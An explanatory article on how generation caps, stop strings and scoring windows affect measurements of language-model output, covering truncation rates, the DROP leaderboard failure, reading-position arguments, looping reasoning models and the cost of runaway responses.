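# How token limits and cut-off responses affect measurements of language model output

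## What is a token limit, and how does a response get cut off?

A language model is a program that continues text. To measure what a model can do or how it behaves, researchers give it a set of prompts, collect its responses and score them with either a fixed rule or a second model. They usually also limit how much the model may write. A response that reaches the limit ends there, even in mid-sentence or mid-calculation, and the scorer sees only what was written up to that point. Some evaluations shorten the text again by giving the scorer only its beginning. Evaluators justify these cuts by saying that users see the beginning first, that some models never stop by themselves, and that long outputs cost too much. How much harm a cut does depends on where the scored content appears in the response, which depends on how the model writes.

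### How a response begins and ends

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units. In an example from *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, the tokenizer splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". A Qwen token covers three to four characters of English on average, so 500 tokens are roughly 300 words. The ratio differs between models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, it warned developers that the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The same token limit may therefore allow different amounts of text for different models.

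To write a response, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary (about 151,600 tokens for Qwen) being the next token. Software then picks either the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains, it adds the chosen token to the prompt, feeds the whole text back to the model and repeats. This loop does not set the length of the response in advance.

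One of several ways the loop can end is that the model generates the end token, which marks the response as finished. The end token is one of a few control tokens in the vocabulary that don't stand for any text. The model assigns it a probability at every step, as it does every other token, and stops in the right place only if training has made the end token probable there.

The evaluator can also choose a stop string, a piece of ordinary text such as "Question:", and the software halts when that string appears in the response. The generation cap is the largest number of new tokens the software lets the model write for one response. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives its usual names as `max_new_tokens` in Hugging Face's software and `max_tokens` in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The context window also limits the response, because it is the most text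 a model can handle at once, prompt and response together.

A token limit is a setting in the software that runs the model. It does not appear in the prompt or affect the token probabilities, so the tokens before the cutoff are the same as they would be without a limit. A response cut off at 200 tokens is the first 200 tokens of a longer response, and the model does not shorten its answer to fit.

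When generation ends, the software records why. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate labels for responses that the model completed (`end_turn`), produced a stop string (`stop_sequence`), reached the cap (`max_tokens`) or filled the context window (`model_context_window_exceeded`). Other labels cover refusals and pauses for tool use. Anthropic advises developers to treat a response that filled the context window as truncated, so an evaluator who counts only the `max_tokens` label will miss some cut-off responses.

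OpenAI's interface for plain text completion uses less specific labels for why a response ended. According to OpenAI's *Completions*, "length" means the response reached the cap, while "stop" covers both a natural end and a stop string. An evaluator who has only the "stop" label cannot tell whether the model finished or a stop string interrupted it.

### Where the answer sits in three kinds of model

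A base model has learned only to continue text. Qwen's developers put an end token after each training document, so a base model trained this way learns where documents end, not where answers end. When asked a question, it may answer in the first few tokens and then continue with another question it made up. It therefore tends to answer early and produce the end token much later.

An assistant model (Qwen calls its versions "Instruct") has had further training on conversations in which every turn closes with an end-of-turn token, and the software treats that token as the end token. Such models usually stop when they have answered. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that, under the same length limit, none of the fine-tuned models' responses were cut off in almost all settings, and at most 4.3 percent of the base models' were. The gap is small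 because the limit was generous for those tasks. Even an assistant model that stops reliably gives its final number near the end of the response when it solves a mathematics problem step by step.

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker, and only then writes the answer and the end token. The trace and the answer normally share one cap. Anthropic describes `max_tokens` as a hard limit on thinking and answer together, and OpenAI counts reasoning tokens towards the total. Traces can be long. Qwen's documentation gives the maximum length of a Qwen3 response as 38,912 tokens with thinking on and 16,384 with it off.

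Verma ran one such model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning trace used all 256 tokens every time, leaving none for the answer.

### Natural length and the truncation rate

A little notation makes it possible to say how hard a cap bites. Let *L* be the natural length of a response, the number of tokens it would have had with no cap, counting the end token. Let *b* be the cap. *L* differs from one response to the next, so the useful quantity is the share of responses that finish within the cap:

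F(b) = Pr(L ≤ b)

The truncation rate is the share of responses that reach the token cap unfinished. It equals 1 − F(b), where b is the cap and F(b) is the share of responses that finish within it. For example, if a model writes five responses under a cap of 200 tokens and two are cut off, the truncation rate is 40%.

| Response | Natural length *L* | Tokens written | Stop reason |
|---|---|---|---|
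| A | 40 | 40 | end token |
| B | 90 | 90 | end token |
| C | 150 | 150 | end token |
| D | 310 | 200 | length |
| E | 700 | 200 | length |

Three of the five responses finish, so F(200) = 0.6 and the truncation rate is 0.4. The natural lengths average 258 tokens, but the recorded lengths average 136, because the software can only record the smaller of *L* and *b*. An evaluator who ran only the capped version would know only that the natural lengths of D and E exceed 200 tokens. Statisticians call such values right-censored. D needed 110 more tokens and E needed 500, but both are recorded as 200 tokens. With a cap of 400, D would finish and F would rise to 0.8, but E would still be incomplete.

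Verma's measurements show F for a real case. Qwen3-8B, this time without a reasoning trace, answered the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, under a series of caps. The truncation rate was 99.1 percent at 128 tokens, 59.2 percent at 256, 3.0 percent at 512 and 0.2 percent at 1,024. About 96 percent of the responses (99.1 minus 3.0) therefore had natural lengths between 129 and 512 tokens. Raising the cap past that range changes very little, because most responses stop well below a high cap. When Verma raised the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens in a companion run, the average response grew from 290.4 tokens to 293.3.

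F depends on the model and the task. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in the Markdown that models write, capped every model's responses at 7,168 tokens and identified truncated ones by the label "length". It truncated 12 to 13 percent of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.2 percent (803 of 4,179) from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The paper links the Flash figure to loops in which the model repeated itself. Some responses like these would never end, in which case F levels off below 1 however high the cap.

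### Capping generation and scoring a window

Some evaluators let the response run on but score only its first *n* tokens or characters, called a scoring window. People easily confuse this with a cap, since a 40-token window and a 40-token cap give the scorer the same text. But a window leaves the rest of the response available to score later, while a cap stops the model from generating it.

The truncation rate and stop reasons show when a token limit cut off a response, but not when a finished response was shortened before scoring. If every response finishes but the scorer receives only the first 40 tokens of each, the truncation rate is still zero and every stop reason is an end token. Readers therefore need to know how many tokens the scorer received as well as the truncation rate.

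*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scored the first 40, 128 and 256 tokens of responses that five models had already written. Every response received the same verdict at 40 tokens as at 256, although many were unfinished at 40. On one set of questions, 248 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B's 348 outputs reached 40 tokens, and 60 reached 256. The number of fully correct responses was 84 at both lengths, because the outputs that finished after 40 tokens still failed on content or format.

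A 40-token cap would not have lowered the correctness score for those tasks, but researchers who had imposed one could not have found that out. The same doubt applies to the 60 outputs that reached 256 tokens, since a higher limit might have changed the score.

### A limit the model can see

Anthropic also lets developers tell the model its token budget for long tasks in which it calls tools and reads their results. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that the company's servers insert into the conversation so that the model can adjust its work and finish before the budget runs out. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it. The enforced limit is still `max_tokens`, which applies to each request separately and cuts off a response that reaches it. In Anthropic's example, the developer sets the budget at 64,000 tokens and `max_tokens` at 128,000.

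A simpler method is to ask the model in the prompt to stay within a limit, but models comply only loosely. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning on GSM8K problems to a stated number of tokens and counted how many it used.

| Tokens requested | Average used, Qwen3-8B | Average used, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the tightest budget on 82.5 percent of the problems and stopped well short of the loosest. Verma concludes that stating a budget in the prompt does not control length, which is fair if the aim is a firm limit. But both models' average lengths rose with the requested budget, so the request did affect how much they wrote.

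Telling a model its token budget can change the response's natural length and alter the text from the first token onwards, so the resulting score describes how the model behaves when asked to be brief. A hard cap cuts off the end of any response that exceeds it, without changing the natural length. Two evaluations that both report "a limit of 1,000 tokens" may have used different methods.

### When a full stop ended the answer

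Stop strings can distort scores in the same way as a cap without raising the truncation rate. In 2023 Hugging Face added a test called DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In DROP, the model reads a paragraph and then counts, sorts or calculates something from it. The main score, F1, measures how much the words of the response overlap with those of the correct answer. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including several that did well on all the other tests.

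Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post traces much of the problem to the stop string, a full stop. None of the five models that the investigators examined closely got a decimal answer right. If the answer was 12.25, generation ended when the model wrote the decimal point after "12".

The same stop string also ended responses too late. The prompt contained worked examples, and good models imitated them by giving the correct answer, leaving a blank line and starting to write another passage. Generation continued until the first full stop in that invented passage, and the extra words lowered the score. A separate fault in the scoring code lowered scores further by failing to recognise a correct number directly followed by a line break.

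Hugging Face tried to correct the scores using the responses it had saved. It cut each response at the first line break and scored what was left, in effect applying a scoring window after the fact. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests. This worked for answers followed by too much text, but it could not fix decimals whose remaining digits had never been generated. In about 10 percent of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the response was correct up to the decimal point, where it was cut off. Of the other responses, 40 percent ended in a number that the stop string might have interrupted. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, so it removed DROP instead.

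Under OpenAI's labels, a response that a stop string cut off at "12" would have the reason "stop", just like a complete response. A low truncation rate is therefore weak evidence that responses are complete, unless the evaluator has also checked that the stop strings won't appear inside the answers.

GSM8K was affected as well as DROP. In a forum post, *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user reported that a colon was ending responses to GSM8K. In the user's example, the model had to average three typing speeds. It worked out the third speed correctly and wrote that the next step was to add the three speeds and "divide by 3:". The response stopped there, before the addition and division that give the correct answer of 52.

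## Is it enough to score what the user sees first?

Chatbots usually display a response while the model is still writing it, a practice known as streaming. The user sees the beginning first, and some evaluators take that as a reason to score only the beginning. Their argument has four steps:

1. A response appears on the screen from its first word onwards.
2. Many readers make up their minds, or leave, before the end.
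3. A fault near the beginning therefore does more damage than the same fault later on.
4. So the beginning is what an evaluation should score.

Another argument for the same practice is that the opening already shows what kind of response is coming, so reading on adds little.

Even if every step of the argument were true, it would justify scoring only the start of a response, not limiting how much the model generates, because a user who stops reading after three lines still has the rest available.

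### How people read a chatbot's answer

Most responses appear gradually, starting with the first word. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes streaming as the default for nearly every chatbot answer. The main exception is a stored answer, which can appear all at once.

No published study seems to record how far people read through a chatbot's answer as it streams. The closest evidence is *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), which used webcams to track the gaze of 59 paid workers as they questioned chatbots and rated the answers. On average, the workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and they spent the most time there when the answer was long. When two answers appeared side by side, though, they focused on the end of the left-hand answer's first line and the start of its next few lines,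 rather than on its opening words. Individuals differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and went back, and some barely read at all.

The set-up probably made people read more than they normally would. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task and rate every answer before asking another question, and the researchers screened out some workers partly because they had looked at too little of the text.

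Studies of search engines suggest that many people do leave early. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* reports a median scroll depth of 30 percent for the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. But half of the users scrolled further than that, and searchers have a page of links to move on to, which chatbot users usually lack. In the laboratory, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026, *An Eye Tracking Study*) found that the "golden triangle" at the top left of a results page still holds when AI-generated text sits above the links, but this finding concerns the layout of a page rather than positions within a long answer.

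Chen and colleagues show that people's verdicts depend on more than the text. They used votes from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The site sometimes streamed a new answer and sometimes showed a stored one almost instantly. Across 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when streamed and 29 percent when shown at once. Voters also rated the same text as less complete when it appeared at once. They evidently did not read the text carefully, but the study did not record where anyone stopped reading.

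A little notation helps to separate the sound part of the argument from the rest. Let *r(t)* be the share of readers who reach token *t*, and let *s(t)* be the harm that a fault at that point does to someone who reads it. The expected damage is

D(t) = r(t) × s(t)

If people read in order, *r(t)*, the share of readers who reach token *t*, can only fall as *t* grows, so the earlier of two equally serious faults does more damage. But a later fault may be more serious. An answer about a medicine may be right for three paragraphs and give the wrong dose in the fourth. If 30 percent of readers reach the dose, and the wrong dose is five times as harmful as a slip in the first line, its expected damage is one and a half times that of the slip. Scoring only the first *n* tokens misses the wrong dose if it comes after them, because this in effect sets *r(t)* to 1 for those tokens and to 0 for the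 rest.

### A hundred tokens to detect the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, which measures how often models reply in a language the user did not want. Its 7,100 prompts cover 15 languages. Some prompts are written in the language the user wants for the reply, while others are in English and ask for a reply in another language. A program identifies the language of each line longer than four words, and a response fails if any of those lines is in the wrong language. The main score, the line-level pass rate, is the share of responses that pass.

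The benchmark's creators justify this strictness by the user's experience, because even one lapse can make a response jarring and hard to understand. They do not extend that reasoning to the 100-token generation cap. They give no reason for the cap when they describe the experiments, and when they discuss limitations they acknowledge only that it may favour models with certain tokenizers and models that write less. They wanted a benchmark that was cheap to run, so they may have chosen the cap to reduce cost.

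At Qwen's ratio for English, 100 tokens are about 60 words. Adults read silently at roughly four words a second, so the benchmark covers about the first 15 seconds of reading, even though one of its prompts asks for a Korean essay of at least 500 words.

The first 100 tokens are enough to detect some failures. Llama 3 70B Instruct, which tends to answer in English whatever the prompt, failed every Korean prompt that called for a Korean reply, and generating more text could not have changed that result. Other failures begin partway through a response. Mixtral 8x7B's reply about the uses of oil began in Chinese and switched to German in the first item of its list.

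Marchisio and colleagues looked for the cause of language switching in 15 Chinese responses from the model Command R, and found nine points where it switched to English. At those points the software was choosing among 3.56 candidate tokens on average, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. The software can pick a token in the wrong language when several continuations are plausible, which can happen anywhere in a response.

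A single bad line fails a response, so extra text can add failures but cannot remove them, except when the language detector occasionally misjudges a line because it was cut short. The pass rate at 100 tokens is therefore close to an upper limit on the pass rate for complete responses. Suppose each stretch of 100 tokens had an independent 1 percent chance of containing a bad line. The pass rate would be 99 percent at 100 tokens and 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent, at 800. Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, so the actual size of the gap is unknown.

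### Judging only the first words

In one kind of system, the opening is what should be evaluated. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, built models small enough to run on a smartwatch or smart glasses. The small model immediately writes the first four to eight words of a response, and a much larger model on a remote server continues it. The user reads the opening while waiting for the rest, so the system cannot retract it.

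The researchers used GPT-4o to score the openers. They told it to treat each opener as the beginning of a longer answer and not to penalise it for being short or incomplete. It gave marks from 1 to 5 for usefulness as a start, relevance, correctness, clarity and concrete content. Ten people marked samples on the same scale, and their overall scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.80.

Without those instructions, the judge might have penalized the small model for leaving out text it was never supposed to write. But scores from a judge told to overlook missing content can't show whether an answer is complete, so Cheng and colleagues separately scored the joined responses for fluency, coherence, repetition and consistency of style. When Qwen3-235B continued openers written by their 28-million-parameter model, the average score was 4.65 for four-word openers, 4.60 for eight-word openers and 4.39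 for sixteen-word openers.

### Predicting the reply from its first token

Some experimental evidence supports the argument that the opening shows what is coming. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, wanted to save the cost of generating boilerplate such as refusals, greetings and "You're welcome". They assembled about 3,000 chats in four classes: harmful requests, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. For each chat, they recorded the probabilities a model gave to the candidates for its first token, then classified the chat using the three others with the most similar probabilities. Accuracy ranged from 97.4 percent for GPT-4o to 99.8 percent for two reasoning models.

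These figures are less impressive than they look because the class labels came from the prompts, not the replies. A chat that ended with the user saying thank you counted as "Thanks" whatever the model wrote next. Part of the accuracy therefore reflects how easy it is to tell a thank-you from a harmful request.

Two other observations suggest that the probabilities carry information about the reply. Some ordinary requests lacked the material they referred to, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence attached. Many of these were close to the refusals, which makes sense because the model could only explain that it was unable to help. A request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved closer to the refusals when the developer's standing instructions forbade the recipe.

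Even so, the method predicts the type of reply, not its quality. It puts all substantive answers in one class, whether right or wrong. It also uses the probabilities of many possible first tokens (the top 20 for GPT-4o), which an evaluator reading only the first written word doesn't have.

### Where the opening misleads

Scoring only the opening can underrate a response that later corrects itself. When asked what TFLite Micro is, Cheng and colleagues' small model began "TFLite Micro is a company that specializes in". TFLite Micro is software for running machine learning on tiny devices, and the larger model corrected the error when it continued the response. Scoring only the first eight words would record a false statement in a response that ended up correct. The larger model had to make such corrections in 3.7 percent of cases after a four-word opening, 8.4 percent after eight words and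 16.4 percent after sixteen.

The length of the window can also change the score. In a reply about kitchen skimmers, a scorer who read only the first four words would find nothing wrong. One who read the first eight would find a nonsensical brand name, and one who read the whole reply would see that the larger model then corrected it.

It is unclear how much a bad start puts users off. Fifteen people compared joined responses, which began with eight words from the small model, with responses that the large model wrote alone. They preferred the joined response 28.0 percent of the time and the large model's 22.7 percent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. This shows that the small model's openers seldom put people off, but it is weak evidence about wrong openers, since only about one in twelve needed correcting. The participants also ranked styles of repair, and preferred a casual change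 of course to an explicit "Correction:". No one compared an early mistake with a late one.

Scoring only what the user sees first works badly for code, because a program has to work as a whole. A program that fails on line 41 is broken even if the first 40 lines are good, and the only way to find out is to run all of it. Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts asking for code, equations or lists from their benchmark because language detectors handle them poorly, so they never tested their 100-token cap on such material. A contract or a medical report raises a similar difficulty, because its reader may rely on every clause, regardless of which appeared first.

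The argument is weaker still for agents, which are models that act through tools such as file editors and email. An agent may start with a sensible plan and delete the wrong folder twenty steps later, and the deletion does harm whether or not anyone is reading.

A reasoning model's first tokens may not be the first ones the user sees. compar:IA shows the reasoning trace in a panel above the answer, but if an interface hides the trace, the first 100 tokens may all be text that no user sees. Verma's 256-token runs of Qwen3-8B ended before any answer had begun. Kainan and Zychlinski avoided this by inserting an empty reasoning trace, so that the next token belonged to the answer. However, a model that skips its reasoning may open its answer differently than it otherwise would. To score what users see, an evaluator has to let the model finish reasoning, discard the trace if the interface hides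 it, and start the window at the first token of the answer.

### What a score for the opening can support

Scoring what the user sees first is enough for claims about the opening, such as whether a response starts in the right language or whether a smartwatch shows a sensible first phrase. First-token probabilities also support claims about the type of reply, at least when the types are as different as a greeting and an explanation.

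Later text cannot undo some faults, such as a line in the wrong language or a leaked password, so the share of openings with such a fault is a minimum for the share of complete responses with one. But later text can correct a factual mistake or introduce a new one, so a correctness score for the opening may be higher or lower than the score for the full answer.

GPT-4 Turbo's average line-level pass rate was 90.3 percent when English prompts asked for a reply in another language. That figure supports the claim that about 90 percent of its responses stayed in the requested language for up to 100 tokens. The share that stayed in it to the end could be lower.

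## Why do some responses never end, and what do they cost?

Some responses, called runaway generations, would never end if the software didn't stop them. The model keeps writing, often repeating itself, without producing an end token. The two remaining reasons for a cap, runaways and cost, overlap because a runaway uses every token the cap allows.

### Training that leaves out the ending

A base model that answers a question and then writes another is working as trained. Its training text includes quizzes and forum pages where one question follows another, so a prompt with five questions and answers looks like a document that will contain a sixth.

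Fine-tuning a base model into an assistant normally teaches it to stop, because each example closes with an end token. At every position in an example, training makes the token that comes next more probable. If the examples lack an end token, or the training software skips it, training doesn't make stopping more probable. The model may then learn to answer well but keep generating text after the answer.

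*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a subtler fault in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes single bytes, about four of which make up an ordinary token. With greedy decoding, 43 of 100 responses to one character-level task and 53 of 100 to another reached a cap of 16,384 bytes. Half of these responses repeated the same characters, and the other half kept reconsidering the problem in new words. The paper attributes the endless reconsidering to the training data. The model was trained to predict end symbols, but no stretch of training text ended with one, so the model never saw how a very long reasoning trace ends. On seven standard benchmarks, the byte-level model reached the cap no more often than the original model.

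### Why reasoning models loop

Repetition was a problem in early language models. Better assistant training made it less severe, but reasoning models brought it back. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

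Every reasoning model looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on reasoning written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its responses, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. If it had learned to copy QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so the researchers point to imperfect learning as a key cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest and 13 percent of those to the easiest.

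They describe two ways in which imperfect learning can start a loop. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − *p*, and restates something already known with probability *p*. A student that cannot tell the correct step from *n* − 1 plausible alternatives spreads the probability evenly over all *n*, so each gets

(1 − p) / n

Restating a known fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its full probability *p*, while the remaining probability is split among the *n* possible next steps. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the correct step has a probability of only 0.14, so greedy decoding restates the fact and soon faces the same choice again. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze-like puzzle with these numbers. Under greedy decoding, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.5 percent of the time, whereas choosing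 one of the five paths at random would succeed 20 percent of the time.

A model can also loop by repeating a mistake. When OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it made the same error several times, each time reaching a contradiction and starting again. In a version of the puzzle where all five paths were equally good guesses, the trained model was slightly more likely to choose some paths than others, and these tended to be the same paths on later visits.

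A loop reinforces itself once it begins, because text that has repeated ten times makes an eleventh repetition more probable. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a model on data in which one example in a thousand was an endless loop. The model behaved normally at first, but after it had returned to the start several times, the probability of returning again rose towards 1.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, observed a similar change inside a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. When a loop began, nearly all the probability shifted to a single next token. Before repeating text word for word, the model often made the same point in differently worded sentences.

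Duan and colleagues also built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, such as long divisions and logic puzzles, that tend to provoke loops. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Some of their results:

| Model | Type | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | assistant | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
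| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

All types of model fell into digit loops. Statement loops were common mainly in open reasoning models, where their rate ranged from 4 to 45 percent. These rates are high because the problems were chosen to cause trouble. On ordinary AIME problems, no model looped in more than 10 percent of its responses.

Loops also occur in evaluations that were not designed to find them. In *ExpConCAD* (2026), which tests whether models can turn descriptions of shapes into computer-aided designs, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until it filled the context window in 8.5 percent of samples with one method and 10 percent with another. GPT-5 never did. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that cause extremely long output in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, and found the risk in all 12 models they tested,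 including strong models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assembled the prompts from tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure, so their results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Raising the temperature breaks many loops but does not correct the faulty learning. In one version of the maze puzzle, the model at temperature 1 still took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and its responses remained long even when they ended.

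### How decoding can rule out the end token

A response can also run forever because of how the software picks tokens, even if the model always gives stopping a reasonable probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proved this in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020).

Suppose first that the software draws each token from the whole vocabulary, according to the model's probabilities. If the end token always has a probability of at least ξ, a fixed number above zero, then the chance that a response is still unfinished after *t* tokens is

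Pr(L > t) ≤ (1 − ξ)^t

This shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so the response ends with probability one. If ξ is 0.01, at most about one response in 23,000 gets past 1,000 tokens.

Most software chooses each token from only part of the vocabulary. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token, top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. All three methods give the remaining tokens a probability of zero. If the end token has a 1 percent probability at every step but 20 other tokens are always more probable, top-20 sampling discards it every time and the response never ends.

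To prove that such a model can exist, Welleck and colleagues built a small neural network that always makes the end token the least likely. The end token's probability never falls below a fixed minimum, so sampling from the whole vocabulary eventually ends the response with probability one. But if the decoding method discards even just the least likely token, the response never ends.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. To measure that, the researchers trained small networks on Wikipedia sentences and let them generate up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence. Sampling from the whole vocabulary always produced an ending. Greedy decoding left 12.4 percent of continuations unfinished with one type of network and 1.5 percent with another, while top-k and nucleus sampling left at most 0.13 percent unfinished.

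They then fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, gave it the first ten tokens of each passage and let it continue by greedy decoding. They set the limit at 500 tokens so that a batch of responses would fit in the GPU's memory. GPT-2 did not finish 37.9 percent of its continuations within that limit. This is a truncation rate, so it may include continuations that would have ended soon after token 500.

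Welleck and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to keep the end token among the candidates in top-k and nucleus sampling, however low it ranks. That guarantees an ending, though the text may go round in circles first. The other is to build the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step and is always at least

1 − (1 − ε)^t

where ε is a small number chosen in advance. For GPT-2 they set ε to 0.0025, which pushes this minimum above one half after about 277 tokens. From then on the end token is more probable than all other tokens together, and greedy decoding has to choose it. The modified GPT-2 finished every continuation within 500 tokens. However, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

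Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, traced the loss of quality to the rule that the probability of stopping must always rise. A text may end after "I am a boy" or continue with ", and you are a girl." Stopping is much less plausible after "and" than after "boy", so its probability should fall. They therefore required only the minimum probability to rise and let the actual probability move freely above it.

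With ε at 0.00001, the new version predicted text as well as ordinary GPT-2, with a perplexity of 20.69 compared with 20.72. But it left 23 percent of greedy continuations unfinished at 1,000 tokens, compared with 27 percent for ordinary GPT-2. At that setting, the minimum probability of ending takes about 69,000 tokens to reach one half, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. Raising ε to 0.0005 cut the unfinished share to 7 percent but worsened the perplexity to 21.63. Switching ordinary GPT-2 from greedy decoding to top-2 sampling, which picks from the two most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, reduced the unfinished share to zero.

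Even if every response is guaranteed to end eventually, an evaluator still needs to set a cap, because some responses may take far too long to end. But the decoding method affects how many responses reach the cap, so using greedy decoding may cause some of the responses that run on.

### What a few runaways cost

The cost argument is easiest to test with a cap so high that ordinary responses rarely reach it. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) collected 30 responses from each of three models to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, capping each response at 65,536 tokens. Two of the models, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B and Nemotron Super 49B, are reasoning models. The third, Llama 3.3 70B, writes no separate reasoning trace.

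Of the 45,000 responses, 31 reached the cap: 6 from Llama, 9 from Nano and 16 from Super. Chen found that in 25 of them, the last 4,096 tokens exactly repeated a fixed block of at most 2,048 tokens. Four of those 25 ended with the same token repeated over and over. The other six also used very few different tokens near the end. Most of the capped responses were therefore stuck in a loop, and a higher cap would probably have produced only more repetition.

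Chen estimated their cost from the square of their length. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so token 1,000 requires about twice as much of this work as token 500. Ignoring the prompt, the total for a response of *L* tokens is

1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 ≈ L²/2

Attention work grows roughly with the square of a response's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Llama's median response had 463 tokens. One response of 65,536 tokens was about 140 times as long, which makes its squared length about 20,000 times as large.

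| Model | Capped share of responses | Share of tokens | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04% | 4.15% | 60.2% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.06% | 1.28% | 11.4% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 0.11% | 1.83% | 12.8% |

The 60.2 percent is not a share of the bill, because squared length leaves out the large part of a model's work that grows only in proportion to length. Squared length also overstates Nano's work, since many of Nano's layers use a mechanism whose work does not grow with the square of the length. An evaluator who pays per token would have spent about 4 percent of the Llama budget on its six capped responses.

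A few long responses seem to have taken up much of the running time. Llama completed 14,989 of its 15,000 responses in 31 minutes, and the last 11 took almost 40 minutes more. A GPU works efficiently when it handles many responses at once, and by then only a handful were left. Chen had also planned to test the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It finished 4,354 responses in the first twelve minutes but had completed only 4,565 after three hours, so Chen stopped the run. Nobody inspected those responses, so it is not certain that loops caused the slowdown.

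Chen then calculated how lower caps would have affected the responses already collected. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers lost, followed by the percentage of tokens saved.

| Model | Cap of 8,192 | Cap of 16,384 | Cap of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 / 5.4 | 0.00 / 4.3 | 0.00 / 2.6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4.64 / 11.6 | 0.51 / 2.8 | 0.01 / 0.7 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 7.33 / 16.4 | 1.19 / 5.3 | 0.03 / 1.0 |

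Capping responses at 8,192 tokens would have reduced Llama's token use with almost no loss of correct answers. The same cap would have reduced Super's token use by about a sixth but removed more than 7 percent of its correct answers.

With the cap halved to 32,768 tokens, Nano would have lost two correct answers, Super five and Llama none. The squared length of each runaway would also have fallen to a quarter, cutting Llama's total squared length by at least 45 percent. A cap of 8,192 would raise the reduction from Llama's six runaways to about 59 percent. Lowering the cap below 32,768 would therefore add less benefit than the first halving, and it would do most of the damage to the reasoning models.

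### A short cap in practice

The benchmark that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *CaseScope* asks models to diagnose diseases from microscope images. They allowed most models 1,024 new tokens, and models that reason first 4,096. They explain that fixed limits put the models in each group on equal terms and keep the cost bounded, and that some cap is necessary anyway because some outputs repeat a phrase until they reach the limit.

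A limit of 1,024 tokens was ample for most models that answer without reasoning. Excluding MedGemma-1.5-4B, only 36 of 288,260 responses reached the limit. MedGemma reached it in 17.6 percent of its responses, with long, often repetitive explanations.

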